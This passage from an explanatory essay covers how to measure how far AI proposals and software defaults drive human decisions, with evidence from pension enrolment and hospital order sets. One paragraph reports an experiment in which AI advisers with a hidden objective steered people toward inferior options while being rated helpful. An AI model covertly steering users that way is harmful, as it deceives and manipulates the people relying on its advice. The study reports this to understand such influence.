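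Pass-through also captures influence that a count of overrides misses, such as when a police officer who would have rated a risk as "high" sees "low" and settles on "medium". But the measured value holds only for the range of proposals tested, and it would fall towards zero as the proposals became absurd.

With several unordered options, an employer can pick the proposal at random from all those that are acceptable. If there are *K* of them, each equally likely, a person who ignores the proposals will still match 1/*K* of them. When people either follow every proposal or ignore every proposal, the fraction of cases that follow is

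(*K* × acceptance rate − 1)/(*K* − 1).

With four suitable antibiotics and an acceptance rate of 70%, the AI's share is 60%. With two options, the share is twice the acceptance rate, minus one.

In practice, people may accept some proposals and not others. If the AI could propose any of four drugs, a doctor might accept either of the two familiar ones but replace the other two with her favourite. The formula then gives an average over the options, which can hide large differences between them. Reporting a flip rate for each pair of drugs is more informative but needs far more data, since four options make six pairs.

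### How many decisions it takes

The flip rate is a difference between two percentages, each with its own sampling error. For a margin of error of 5 points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level, each arm of the experiment needs about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 770 independent decisions.

The 0.25 is the variance of a two-way choice when people split evenly, which is the worst case. With rates of 80% and 30%, about 570 decisions per arm would be enough. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many decisions.

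However, decisions by the same person are not independent. If each reviewer makes 20 decisions, all in one arm, and the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer is 0.1, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 2,230 per arm, or about 112 reviewers per arm. It is usually better to give every reviewer both kinds of proposal, because a reviewer's general preference for A then raises both rates and mostly cancels out in the difference between them. Differences in how readily reviewers follow proposals do not cancel out, so an experiment with five reviewers provides little evidence about the other two hundred, however many files the five review.

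A handful of cases is too few to score an individual reviewer. If a reviewer decides 20 cases, ten with each proposal, the estimated flip rate has a margin of error of about 44 points. Sample size also limits medical trials of defaults. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) enrolled 515 patients at 20 clinics, and the margin of error would be almost 9 points even if the patients were split equally between two arms.

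A coin flip in every case may also change the AI's share, which it is supposed to measure. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a person's response to one recommendation depends on the whole rule that generates it. A manager will treat "hire" differently if the software recommends hiring everybody. Reviewers who notice that the proposals have become erratic may stop following them, and the experiment would then understate the AI's usual share.

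The employer can instead swap the proposal in only a tenth of eligible cases. The employer still compares the same two rates, but the acceptance-rate formula no longer applies because the two proposals are no longer equally likely. Reaching a 5-point margin takes about 4,270 independent decisions instead of 1,540, but only about 430 of them involve a swapped proposal, down from 770.

### When nobody can flip a coin for each case

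Software often has one default setting for everybody, but a hospital can still switch it back and forth, proposing seven days in some weeks and five in others, in random order. This *switch-back* design protects against slow changes, such as a winter rise in infections, that would distort a single before-and-after comparison. Its weakness is that habits carry over. A doctor who spent last week signing five-day orders may keep prescribing five days after the default changes, which makes the proposal look less influential than it is. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare. That matters because ten weeks with a thousand orders each are closer to ten observations than to ten thousand.

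If an employer is introducing an AI anyway, it can do so at different times for different people. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which chance assigns some reviewers to have the AI throughout and some never to have it. Others get it at staggered dates, and others lose it at staggered dates. On any given day, this allows four comparisons:

- People who are using the AI for the first time, against people who have never had it, show its immediate effect.
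- Long-standing users against first-time users show the effect of getting used to it.
- People who have just lost it, against people who never had it, show whether using it has changed how they decide alone.
- Long-standing users against people who never had it show the total effect, which is the sum of the first two.

Wang and Baiocchi define these effects in terms of results, such as patients' health, but the same comparisons work for the decisions themselves. If proposals move first-time users' choices by 20 points and long-standing users' choices by 35, habit accounts for the extra 15 points, which a week-long pilot would not have shown.

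Most randomised trials of algorithmic assistance don't account for the way people adapt to it over time. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 and found that 51 did. They also show that a common design, which shows or hides the AI at random in each case, gives biased results when people adapt. Each reviewer sees the AI's proposals less often than she would in normal use, and she makes her "unaided" decisions while using the AI in other cases. Swapping one proposal for another avoids part of this bias, because the reviewer sees a proposal in every case. Staggering the introduction of an AI compares having it with not having it, so to measure the flip rate, an employer would have to stagger a switch between two sets of proposals instead.

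A vendor's update to the model provides such a switch without anybody planning it, because the old and new versions will disagree about some cases. If the employer can run both versions silently on every case, it can pick out the cases where the old version proposes A and the new one proposes B. If staff chose A in 75% of these cases before the update and 40% after it, that suggests a flip rate of 35 points. The cases where both versions propose the same thing serve as a check. If the choice of A fell by 3 points there too, something other than the change in proposals caused that drop, and 32 points is a better estimate.

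The result covers only cases where the versions disagree, which are probably closer calls than most. An update can also bring more persuasive explanations or a new screen layout, and the comparison would then mix their effects with the effect of changing the proposal. Releasing the new version to a random half of the staff first would at least remove the difference in timing.

A fixed threshold can work in a similar way. VioGén rated women just below its threshold as low risk and women just above it as medium, although their situations could hardly have differed much. If the officers' final levels jump at the threshold, the proposal caused the jump, as long as nobody has adjusted the score. That condition fails if officers can redo the form until they like the result, and an unusually large number of scores just above the threshold would be a sign of this.

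### Which proposals may be swapped?

In real decisions, experimenters should swap only options that are both defensible in the case at hand. A hospital could choose at random between five and seven days when its specialists accept either, but not when a patient's condition calls for seven. With invented scenarios, experimenters can also test inferior options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. The choices included a weight-loss medication and how to handle a fight with a close friend. The advisers raised the odds that participants preferred an inferior option by roughly five to eight times, and most participants still called them helpful. Experimenters could not ethically do this to real patients, and the participants'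 favourable ratings suggest that complaints would not have stopped it.

Halpern and colleagues protected patients who were making real decisions. An ethics board approved the study, and the university's lawyers judged every version of the form consistent with state law. Patients gave written consent, knew that their form would be assigned at random, and could choose any option on it. Afterwards an investigator explained the defaults, read each patient's choices back and offered the chance to change them. Only two of 95 patients reconsidered, and neither changed the treatment they had chosen. Telling people about the experiment therefore need not destroy the effect, although it could make reviewers at work more careful than usual.

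A default can be hard to justify even when every option is defensible. *Nudges and hard choices* urges particular care with defaults in momentous choices and discusses Halpern and colleagues' work on end-of-life care as an example. Comfort and life extension are both reasonable goals, but it matters enormously to a dying patient which one her treatment follows. When the evidence is balanced, the length of an antibiotic course is a much easier case.

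Consent is also more complicated when the person who sees the proposal is not the person affected by the result. Wang and Baiocchi note that this is common with algorithmic assistance, where a physician sees the alert but the outcome affects the patient. A doctor's agreement to take part in an experiment doesn't settle the question of consent for her patients, so an ethics board has to consider both.

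Randomising proposals may also benefit patients, because it can show which option works better. Suppose 8% of patients relapse when the software proposes a seven-day course and 9% when it proposes five days, and the flip rate is 50 points. If nobody defies, the whole difference comes from the half of cases where the decision changes with the proposal, so the shorter course raises the relapse rate by 2 points among them. As McLaughlin and Spiess state, this reasoning requires that the proposal affect the outcome only through the decision. That condition fails if, for example, a doctor who overrides the software also follows up more closely.

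Ethics limits which cases can be tested, so the measured share covers only part of the caseload. In the parking office, perhaps one case in ten is close enough for either answer to be defensible. If the flip rate in those cases is 80 points and nobody would choose the opposite of whatever the AI proposed, the AI decides 80% of them, or 8% of the office's caseload. The other 90% of cases remain untested, so the AI's share of the whole caseload could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Testing the obvious cases requires proposing something wrong, which is acceptable only if somebody intercepts the decision before it takes effect.

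## Why do people keep defaults, and how large is the effect?

A flip rate shows that decisions depend on the proposal, but not why. Reviewers might be saving time, taking the proposal as advice, or treating it as the settled position, so that any change has to be justified. An employer who wants people to decide more for themselves needs to know which, because a remedy for one cause may not address the others. Most of the evidence comes from retirement plans, shops and consent forms, with no AI involved.

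The founding field study is Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), which examined 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer. It compared people hired when new staff had to sign up themselves with people hired after the employer switched to automatic enrolment. The employer then enrolled new staff at a preset contribution rate and in a preset fund, and they could change or refuse either. Participation was much higher after the switch, and *When and why defaults influence decisions*, by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), puts the difference at 50%.

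The more informative result is that a substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the preset rate and the preset fund, a combination few earlier hires had picked. Baseline agreement with that combination was therefore low, and most people who kept it would presumably have done something else if left to sign up themselves.

### Effort, advice and the status quo

Madrian and Shea attributed employees' tendency to keep the default to inertia and to their taking it as investment advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three mechanisms, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

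*Ease* is the effort a person saves by leaving the default alone. If a doctor leaves the AI's antibiotic order at seven days only because changing it takes extra clicks, making the change as quick as signing should lower the flip rate. It also shouldn't matter whether the seven-day duration came from an AI, a colleague or a typing error.

People can keep a default even when changing it takes little effort. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which changing one's enrolment in an employer's plan feels like a $250 expense, and new staff don't fully own the employer's contributions until after two years. These assumptions, together with normal job turnover and limits on withdrawals, are enough to explain why people don't join a plan promptly when they have to sign up, and don't leave when the employer enrols them.

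Time pressure has a similar effect. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) report four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a bigger advantage when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. If that holds at work, the same software will make a larger share of the decisions when people are busy.

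*Endorsement* means that people treat the default as advice, since somebody presumably chose it for a reason. If the doctor keeps the seven days because she assumes the proposal is well informed, making overrides easier won't lead her to override more often. The flip rate should instead depend on how competent and well-meaning she thinks the software is. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

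People can learn how reliable a default is. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, had 306 people choose among three shapes in each of 40 rounds, with one shape already selected. Each shape had an area and a price, and participants earned the area minus the price. The preselected shape was the best of the three more often for some participants than for others. Nobody told them how often, but they saw all three payoffs after each choice. In 12 of the rounds, which looked like the rest, the software preselected a shape at random. Even in those rounds, people followed the default in proportion to how often it had been the best option so far.

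Participants who had seen good defaults kept following them in rounds where the default was no better than chance. If people reviewing an AI's proposals behave the same way, the AI's share of decisions will grow as its record improves, including in cases where its proposals are wrong. However, the shapes task was quick and gave instant feedback, while a housing officer may wait years to learn whether a proposal was good, or never learn.

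*Endowment* is the tendency to treat the default as something one already has. People then judge the alternatives as gains or losses against it, and losses weigh more. If the software proposes seven days of treatment, choosing five means giving up two days of treatment, whereas if it proposes five, choosing seven means accepting two more days of side effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention a study in which arbitrarily labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive. Making overrides quicker wouldn't remove this effect either. Asking the doctor for her own number before she sees the software's might, because she would then have a different starting point. Endowment seems most likely to matter for renewals, where the AI proposes continuing what the patient already takes.

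A hospital could separate effort from the other two reasons by showing "five days" and "seven days" as equally large buttons and randomly marking one as suggested. Either choice takes one click, so effort can't explain any remaining flip rate.

Telling people that they are looking at a default is probably a weak remedy. A default is one kind of nudge, which is a change to how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that disclosing a nudge doesn't change how susceptible people are to it. Their susceptibility does depend on whether they already wanted the option. A label reading "suggested by AI" might therefore have little effect, and a proposal the doctor half favours will sway her more easily than one she dislikes.

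### An average of 27 points

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Every study compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (*d*), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. This is a flip rate, since opting in and opting out are opposite defaults, and it is a little below the 34 points that Halpern and colleagues found with advance directives.

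The spread is as important as the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning the default reduced uptake of the option it favoured. About 98% of the variation was not due to sampling error. Nearly two-thirds of the variation lay between studies within the same article, so researchers running a series of similar studies could still get very different effects for different defaults. An employer therefore can't use an average to determine the effect of its own software.

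To find out which mechanisms went with larger effects, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Each point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, added 0.32 to *d*. A default that clearly reads as a recommendation would have an effect about 0.64 larger than one that doesn't, and that difference is almost as large as the average effect. Endowment, rated as present or absent, added 0.31, although this result became less certain in one of the checks, and ease did not add to the effect.

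The effort of opting out may still matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that it hardly varied across the studies, while it varies a lot among real defaults. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) covers interventions that add or remove friction. Those that worked through effort had the largest average effect, at 0.52, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for the other kinds. The effort of overriding an AI's proposal also varies enormously, from changing one number to rewriting three pages of a report.

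### Does publication bias explain it?

Averages like these will be too high if journals mostly publish studies that found an effect. The dispute over this began with a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which covered all kinds of nudges. It pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average *d* of 0.43, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

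*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by averaging over several statistical models. Some of these models estimate how much more likely a study is to be published if its result is significant, and others estimate how reported effects grow as studies get less precise. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used another correction and got an average of about zero.

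Neither figure is an estimate for defaults. Mertens and colleagues group defaults with other changes to how options are arranged, under the label "structure". The correction by Maier and colleagues reduced this group's average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a real one. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. For nudges that only give information, they found strong evidence against any average effect. The published evidence for structural nudges is therefore weaker than it looks, but defaults might still account for much of the effect that remains after correction.

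Another well-known comparison, by DellaVigna and Linos, examined 126 trials by government nudge units, covering 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* recounts that the nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. Choi and colleagues note that the comparison excludes nudges that change a default, so it can't show that default effects shrink in the same way.

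Researchers also disagree about what a corrected average means. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* responds to a critique by the research-methods blog Data Colada, which objected to pooling such different studies. Maier and colleagues had already allowed that some nudges might work even if the average is zero. Replication Index goes further, pointing out that 91% of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so centring the curve near zero implies that many negative results were never published. Alternatively, most nudges might do very little and a few might do a lot, with hardly any backfiring. The data alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the second looks at least as plausible for defaults, since it is hard to see why preselecting an option would put people off it half the time.

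Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their data for missing studies and concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Adding eight hypothetical studies to compensate raised the average effect to 0.80. This is mildly reassuring, but the check infers missing studies from a lopsided pattern of results, which could have other causes when results vary this much.

Employers' records are better evidence that large default effects exist. Choi and colleagues used pension records from a company that runs plans for about 200 firms. At one firm with about 27,000 new hires over two years, automatic enrolment raised the fraction of staff contributing in their fourth month by 72 percentage points, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. However, the firms are not a random sample. The researchers found some of the default policies by searching for sudden jumps in the number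 of people at a single contribution rate, and a default that nobody kept would not have caused a jump.

The dispute continues. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reach much the same conclusion about climate nudges as Maier and colleagues did about nudges in general. Jachimowicz and colleagues had already found that defaults had weaker effects on environmental choices and stronger ones on shopping. A hospital or council planning an experiment could reasonably use 27 points as a first guess when calculating its sample size, as long as it is prepared for an effect of 5 or 70 points.

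### After the click

A 2022 US law requires most new workplace retirement plans to enrol staff automatically and raise their contributions over time unless they opt out, according to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*. To estimate how much such policies add to people's savings in the long run, Choi and colleagues compared 62,430 people hired in the year after nine firms introduced them with 55,937 hired in the year before.

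The size of the effect depends heavily on how long it is measured. The average increase in saving at the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment was as follows.

| What the estimate takes into account | Extra saving, as % of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.20 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84 |
| Also employer contributions that leavers forfeited | 1.48 |
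| Also savings that leavers withdrew as cash | 0.62 |

The first drop comes mostly from employees who had to sign up themselves. They joined late, but then raised their contributions faster than automatically enrolled employees did. Employees were also less passive than economists had assumed. About half of those still at the automatic-enrolment firms after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

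Withdrawals account for more than half of the total decline. On average, people took out 42% of their balance when they left a job. Automatic enrolment had also created many small accounts, and employers could close accounts under $1,000 and send the owners their money without asking.

Choi and colleagues also report a result closer to the AI's share. At the average firm, automatic enrolment reduced the fraction of employees who saved nothing by 25 percentage points counting contributions alone, but by 12 points after forfeitures and withdrawals. The default still changed whether some people ended up with savings, but only about half as many as when counting contributions alone.

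Measuring acceptance too early can mislead in the same way. Some plans raise an employee's contribution every year unless she objects. An influential earlier study put acceptance of these increases at 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually rose in 21 plans, and found that they did for 43% of employees on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Some of the others were already at or above their plan's maximum, but even among employees below the maximum, only 54% had an increase on the first date.

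These estimates come from only nine firms, the people hired before and after the change often differed in age or pay, and the long-run figures depend on the assumption that employees behave the same way in every later job. But the decline is so large that these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain it.

An AI's share of decisions can be larger when measured at the click than when measured in final outcomes. Suppose half of a hospital's antibiotic orders would change from seven days to five if the software proposed five. The AI's share of the signed orders is 50%. If many patients stop taking the tablets on day five regardless of the prescribed length, the AI's share of the treatments patients actually receive is smaller. The two shares are the same if nobody can reverse the decision, as when the council has given the flat to another family.

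A default's share of outcomes can shrink without people taking back control. When an employer closes a leaver's $900 account, it undoes the default's effect, but nobody has reconsidered whether she should save. A patient who loses his tablets hasn't reviewed the prescription. To find out whether people are correcting the AI, a hospital would have to record who changed the treatment and why, as well as what the patient ended up taking. It should also follow every order in the experiment, including cancelled ones. Most earlier pension studies followed only the employees who stayed, so they missed much of what happened to leavers' savings.

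## What happened when hospitals changed their default orders?

Hospitals change the defaults in their record software fairly often, usually to prevent harm or save money, and the software logs what doctors order before and after. Many of these defaults are in *order sets*, menus of orders that doctors tend to place together, such as a blood transfusion and the tests that go with it. Preselected items are ordered unless the doctor unticks them, while optional items have to be ticked. When a hospital preselects an item that used to be optional, the doctors, patients and medical evidence mostly stay the same, so a sudden jump in orders is probably due to the default. These cases also resemble the AI-drafted antibiotic order, because a busy doctor is signing something the software has already filled in.

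### A blood test switched on and off

*Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* (Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2015) examined a year of records from a Pennsylvania teaching hospital with about 550 beds. Doctors there ordered transfusions of platelets, which help blood clot, through an order set that also offered a platelet count after the transfusion. The count was optional until 2012, when the hospital preselected it for about three months and then made it optional again.

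| Setting of the platelet count | Transfusion orders | Orders that included a count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 1,312 | 91 | 7% |
| Preselected | 1,256 | 746 | 59.4% |
| Optional again | 717 | 54 | 7.5% |

Preselected and optional are opposite defaults, so the flip rate is about 52 points. Doctors ticked the test in only 7% of orders when it was optional, so they would have chosen the opposite of the default, whichever way it was set, in at most 7%. The default's share of these decisions is therefore between 52% and 66%. Doctors left the optional setting alone in 93% of orders, but in more than half of those they would apparently have let the test go ahead if the software had preselected it.

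The return to 7.5% makes a convincing case that the default caused the jump, even though the study wasn't randomised. Another cause, such as a new group of trainees who ordered more blood tests, would have had to appear in the week of the first change and disappear in the week of the second. Olson and colleagues also found no change in the hospital's recommendations about the test. They report a similar jump for a red-cell test, from 8.3% to 57.5% of transfusions, though the hospital never switched that default back.

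Olson and colleagues counted a test only if the doctor ordered it within five minutes of the transfusion, so the 52 points leave out tests ordered later. A doctor who left the box unticked and asked for a platelet count with the next morning's blood tests appears in the data as not having ordered one. The default's effect on whether patients had a count at all could be much smaller than 52 points.

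Olson and colleagues conclude that doctors follow order sets with little thought about what the patient needs. This is a bit too strong, because doctors unticked the preselected test in 41% of orders, which must have taken some thought. The researchers also suggest that the effect may be larger at a teaching hospital, where trainees place most of the orders and have fewer established habits.

Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023) slightly misreport this case in their systematic review, *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*. They give the three rates as percentages of patients, but these are percentages of transfusion orders. They also write that the researchers reversed the default to confirm that it was driving the orders, but in the original account, the hospital reversed it because clinicians objected. The extra tests meant drawing more blood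 through central lines, tubes that lead into a large vein, and the clinicians feared more infections, especially among patients with cancer and blood diseases.

Doctors mostly left the software's setting in place on individual orders. But as a group, they saw a consequence they didn't like and got the setting changed within about three months. A share measured order by order doesn't capture this collective control.

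### Other default changes

Raban and colleagues found nine default changes in hospital record systems, and all nine moved care in the intended direction. They count the platelet test among the improvements, although the hospital later decided against that change, so "improvement" here means that orders moved the way the designers wanted. One hospital stopped preselecting telemetry, the continuous monitoring of a patient's heart, and the share of patients with telemetry orders fell from 79.1% to 21.3%. This drop of 58 percentage points was larger than the change for platelet counts.

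One of the nine shows that a default's effect depends on how often doctors already place the order. A hospital preselected several orders in its order set for children admitted with asthma. Orders to measure how fast a child could breathe out rose from 18.8% to 55.9%, but orders to weigh the child rose only from 79.2% to 94.8%. Doctors already ordered a weight for most children, so the default could add at most 21 percentage points.

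All nine studies found an effect, which probably overstates how reliably changing a default works. None of the studies had a low risk of bias, and a hospital that changed a default and saw no effect had little reason to publish the result. But publication bias is unlikely to explain jumps of 50 points in a hospital's own records.

Doctors don't always do what the computer suggests. Raban and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 100% of alerts, the warnings that interrupt them while they work. A doctor who dismisses an alert or ignores a preselected test is probably just getting on with her work, but dismissing the alert keeps her own order, while ignoring the test keeps the software's. A high override rate for alerts therefore doesn't show that the same doctors resist defaults.

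### How many opioid tablets?

The default for an opioid prescription is a number of tablets, so researchers can measure pass-through. American hospitals have been trying to reduce how many painkillers patients have left over, and their software often prefilled a quantity of 20 or 30 tablets.

Montoy and colleagues (2020) randomised the default number of opioid tablets on prescriptions at two Californian emergency departments. According to HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020), they assigned each four-week period a default of 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or a blank that the prescriber had to fill in. The staff did not know about the changes or the study. NEJM Journal Watch adds that the departments used their usual defaults, 12 tablets at one and 20 at the other, for eight weeks before and after the trial. The analysis covered 4,320 prescriptions.

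Pass-through was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), so a default ten tablets higher raised the average prescription by about two tablets. In a model that adjusted for other differences between prescriptions, including the patient's age and sex, pass-through dropped to 0.08, or less than one extra tablet for the same ten-tablet difference.

The number of tablets prescribed didn't rise steadily with the default either. Doctors prescribed 1.8 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 5, but also only 1.8 more with a default of 15. The six settings (including the blank and the two usual defaults) make fifteen pairs. Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) reports no difference in six pairs and a reversed result in one, where doctors prescribed more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12. Twelve was the usual default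 at only one of the two hospitals, so this comparison is partly between hospitals, and doctors at that hospital may have prescribed less anyway.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues ran a larger trial in the Bronx, reported in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (2021). They randomised 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments. Half got a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions, and the other half kept their existing defaults, typically 30 or blank. The trial covered 21,331 patients, each with one new prescription.

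At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54%. At the other sites, where the software didn't change, it rose from 28% to 36%. After adjustment, the new default accounted for 7.6 percentage points, or about half of the rise at the sites that had it. Without the other sites for comparison, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the default.

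Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the default also cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. This result is less reliable because the reduction appears only after adjustment. In the raw figures, the average fell from 32 to 25 tablets with the new default and from 45 to 35 without it. A few very large prescriptions dominate these averages, since the median was 15 tablets at the start. If the estimate is right and the typical default fell by 20 tablets, pass-through was about 0.1, close to the lower figure from California. The effect didn't wear off, and from six months onwards the fraction of small prescriptions at the new-default sites rose by another 2 percentage points relative to the other sites.

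Two other hospital systems reported much bigger changes. Yale's hospitals cut the default prescription after surgery from 30 pills to 12, and Chiu and colleagues (2018) found that the median prescription fell from 30 to 20. The 12 pills allowed one tablet every six hours for three days, according to a later follow-up, *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (2024). *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) studied adolescents and young adults who had their tonsils out at the University of Michigan. One surgical service cut its default from 30 doses to 12, and prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose from 1 in 70 to 27 in 61. At a second service, which kept its old software, they went from 2 in 46 to none.

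### Why the opioid estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is only about how the change is measured. Yale's median prescription fell by 10 pills when the default fell by 18, but that doesn't show that the average fell by a similar amount, because a median can jump when very little has changed. If 55 of 100 prescriptions are for 30 pills and 45 are for 20, the median is 30. If six of the 30-pill prescriptions then change to 20, the median drops to 20, while the average falls by 0.6 pills.

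Counting prescriptions that match the default exactly makes the effect look largest. At Michigan, the share that matched rose by 45.5 percentage points after adjustment for the other service, with a wide confidence interval of 32 to 59. The average prescription fell from 22.3 doses to 16.1. Relative to the other service, it fell by 29%, or about 6.5 doses. The default was cut by 18 doses, from 30 to 12, so pass-through was about 0.36. The two results are consistent because the average was already well below 30 under the old default, so many of the prescriptions that moved to 12 can't have started at 30. A prescription that went from 20 doses to 12, for example, changed by only 8.

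The same reasoning probably explains much of the weak response in the Bronx. The default there was often 30 tablets, but the median prescription was 15, so at least half of the prescriptions were already for 15 or fewer. Those prescribers had been overriding the old default or starting from a blank. Lowering a default that people ignore does nothing until it gets close to what they would choose, and after that it may matter a lot. The average pass-through of 0.1 between 30 and 10 could therefore reflect almost no effect over most of that range and a much larger one near 10.

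The effect of a default also depends on whether it replaces another default or a blank. In *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, Delgado and colleagues (2018) studied two emergency departments that replaced a blank with a default of 10 tablets. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. Raban and colleagues note that the average number of tablets didn't change significantly, so prescriptions became more uniform but not clearly smaller. A default of 10 can lead a doctor who would have prescribed 6 tablets to prescribe more, as well as lead one who would have prescribed 15 to prescribe fewer.

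Removing a default has had less consistent effects. Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*, found that the median prescription fell from 20 tablets to 15 after an emergency department removed a default of 20. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found 15% fewer tablets per prescription after a similar change, though the response differed among trainees, senior doctors and other prescribers. But in California a blank quantity field was one of the randomised settings, and Bachhuber and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on removing defaults as mixed. Santistevan's and Lord's teams each compared a single department before and after the change, at a time when opioid prescribing in the Bronx was falling even without a software change.

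Some of the variation comes from differences between workplaces. *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing* describes a pilot that introduced the same 15-pill default at two sites. Prescriptions for 15 pills rose from 15.9% to 37.2% at one site and from 4.1% to 7.2% at the other, where the increase could have been chance. At Michigan the default applied to one operation in a service with standard routines, and its designers had chosen 12 after asking patients how many doses they actually took. The Bronx default applied to everything from back pain to abdominal pain. A single number will fit many of those patients poorly, so doctors have good reason to change it.

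### A painkiller already ticked

Two trials in San Francisco tested defaults for ordering non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as ibuprofen, a choice with more at stake than ordering a blood test. NSAIDs can reduce the need for opioids but can harm patients with kidney disease or a history of bleeding. The trials are easy to confuse because the same team ran both at the same three hospitals, using the same admission order set, and published both in 2023.

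The earlier trial had no preselected drug. *A behavioral intervention to promote use of multimodal pain medication* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023) randomised 1,200 clinicians, who admitted patients 20,085 times between November 2020 and August 2021. One group had to either order an NSAID or click to indicate that the patient shouldn't have one. The other group saw the same options but could skip them. Both groups ordered NSAIDs in 22% of admissions, so requiring a choice made no difference, and the hospitals dropped the extra click.

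*Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023) reports the later trial, which did use a default. The trial ran from March 2022 to March 2023 and covered 9,595 admissions. One group of clinicians saw an NSAID order that was already ticked. The comparison group had to choose whether to order one, as the first group had in the earlier trial. Clinicians ordered NSAIDs in 43% of admissions when the order was already ticked and 36% when they had to choose.

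The 7-point difference compares a proposal with no proposal, so it isn't a flip rate, but the earlier trial helps estimate one. In that trial, an optional order, which is the opposite default to a ticked one, gave the same result as the required answer. If this was still true a year later, the flip rate would also be about 7 points, a small fraction of the 52 points for platelet counts.

The drugs' risks are an obvious reason for the smaller effect, and both groups saw a list of them just below the order. The way orders were counted probably matters too. Bongiovanni and colleagues counted any NSAID order placed up to the end of the first full day in hospital, so they included orders from doctors who skipped the box but ordered the drug that evening. Olson's team would not have counted those orders. The effect on whether patients received the drug was smaller still, at 4 percentage points.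 Nurses gave an NSAID in 34% of admissions in the ticked group and 30% in the other.

The default had a modest effect, but it raised NSAID orders about as much for patients who probably shouldn't have had the drug as for everyone else. Among patients with a recorded reason to avoid NSAIDs, clinicians ordered one for 18% when they had to choose and 25% when the order was already ticked, a rise of about 7 points. For all other patients, the rate rose about 6 points, from 43% to 49%. If doctors had checked each ticked order against the patient's history, nearly all of the increase should have been among the suitable patients. Some of the orders for at-risk patients may have been reasonable, since the researchers identified the risks from billing codes and problem lists, and the trial found no significant increase in harm among these patients. Even so, Bongiovanni and colleagues recommend safety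 checks wherever a hospital ticks a drug in advance.

The trials also show that a before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable. When an answer was required, the NSAID rate was 22% in the earlier trial and 36% in the later one. This 14-point rise under the same design was twice the effect of the default. The later trial left out neurosurgeons, which may explain part of the rise. A hospital that had ticked the box by default in 2022 and compared the results with 2021 would have concluded that the default's effect was three times its actual size.

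### Surgeons who didn't notice

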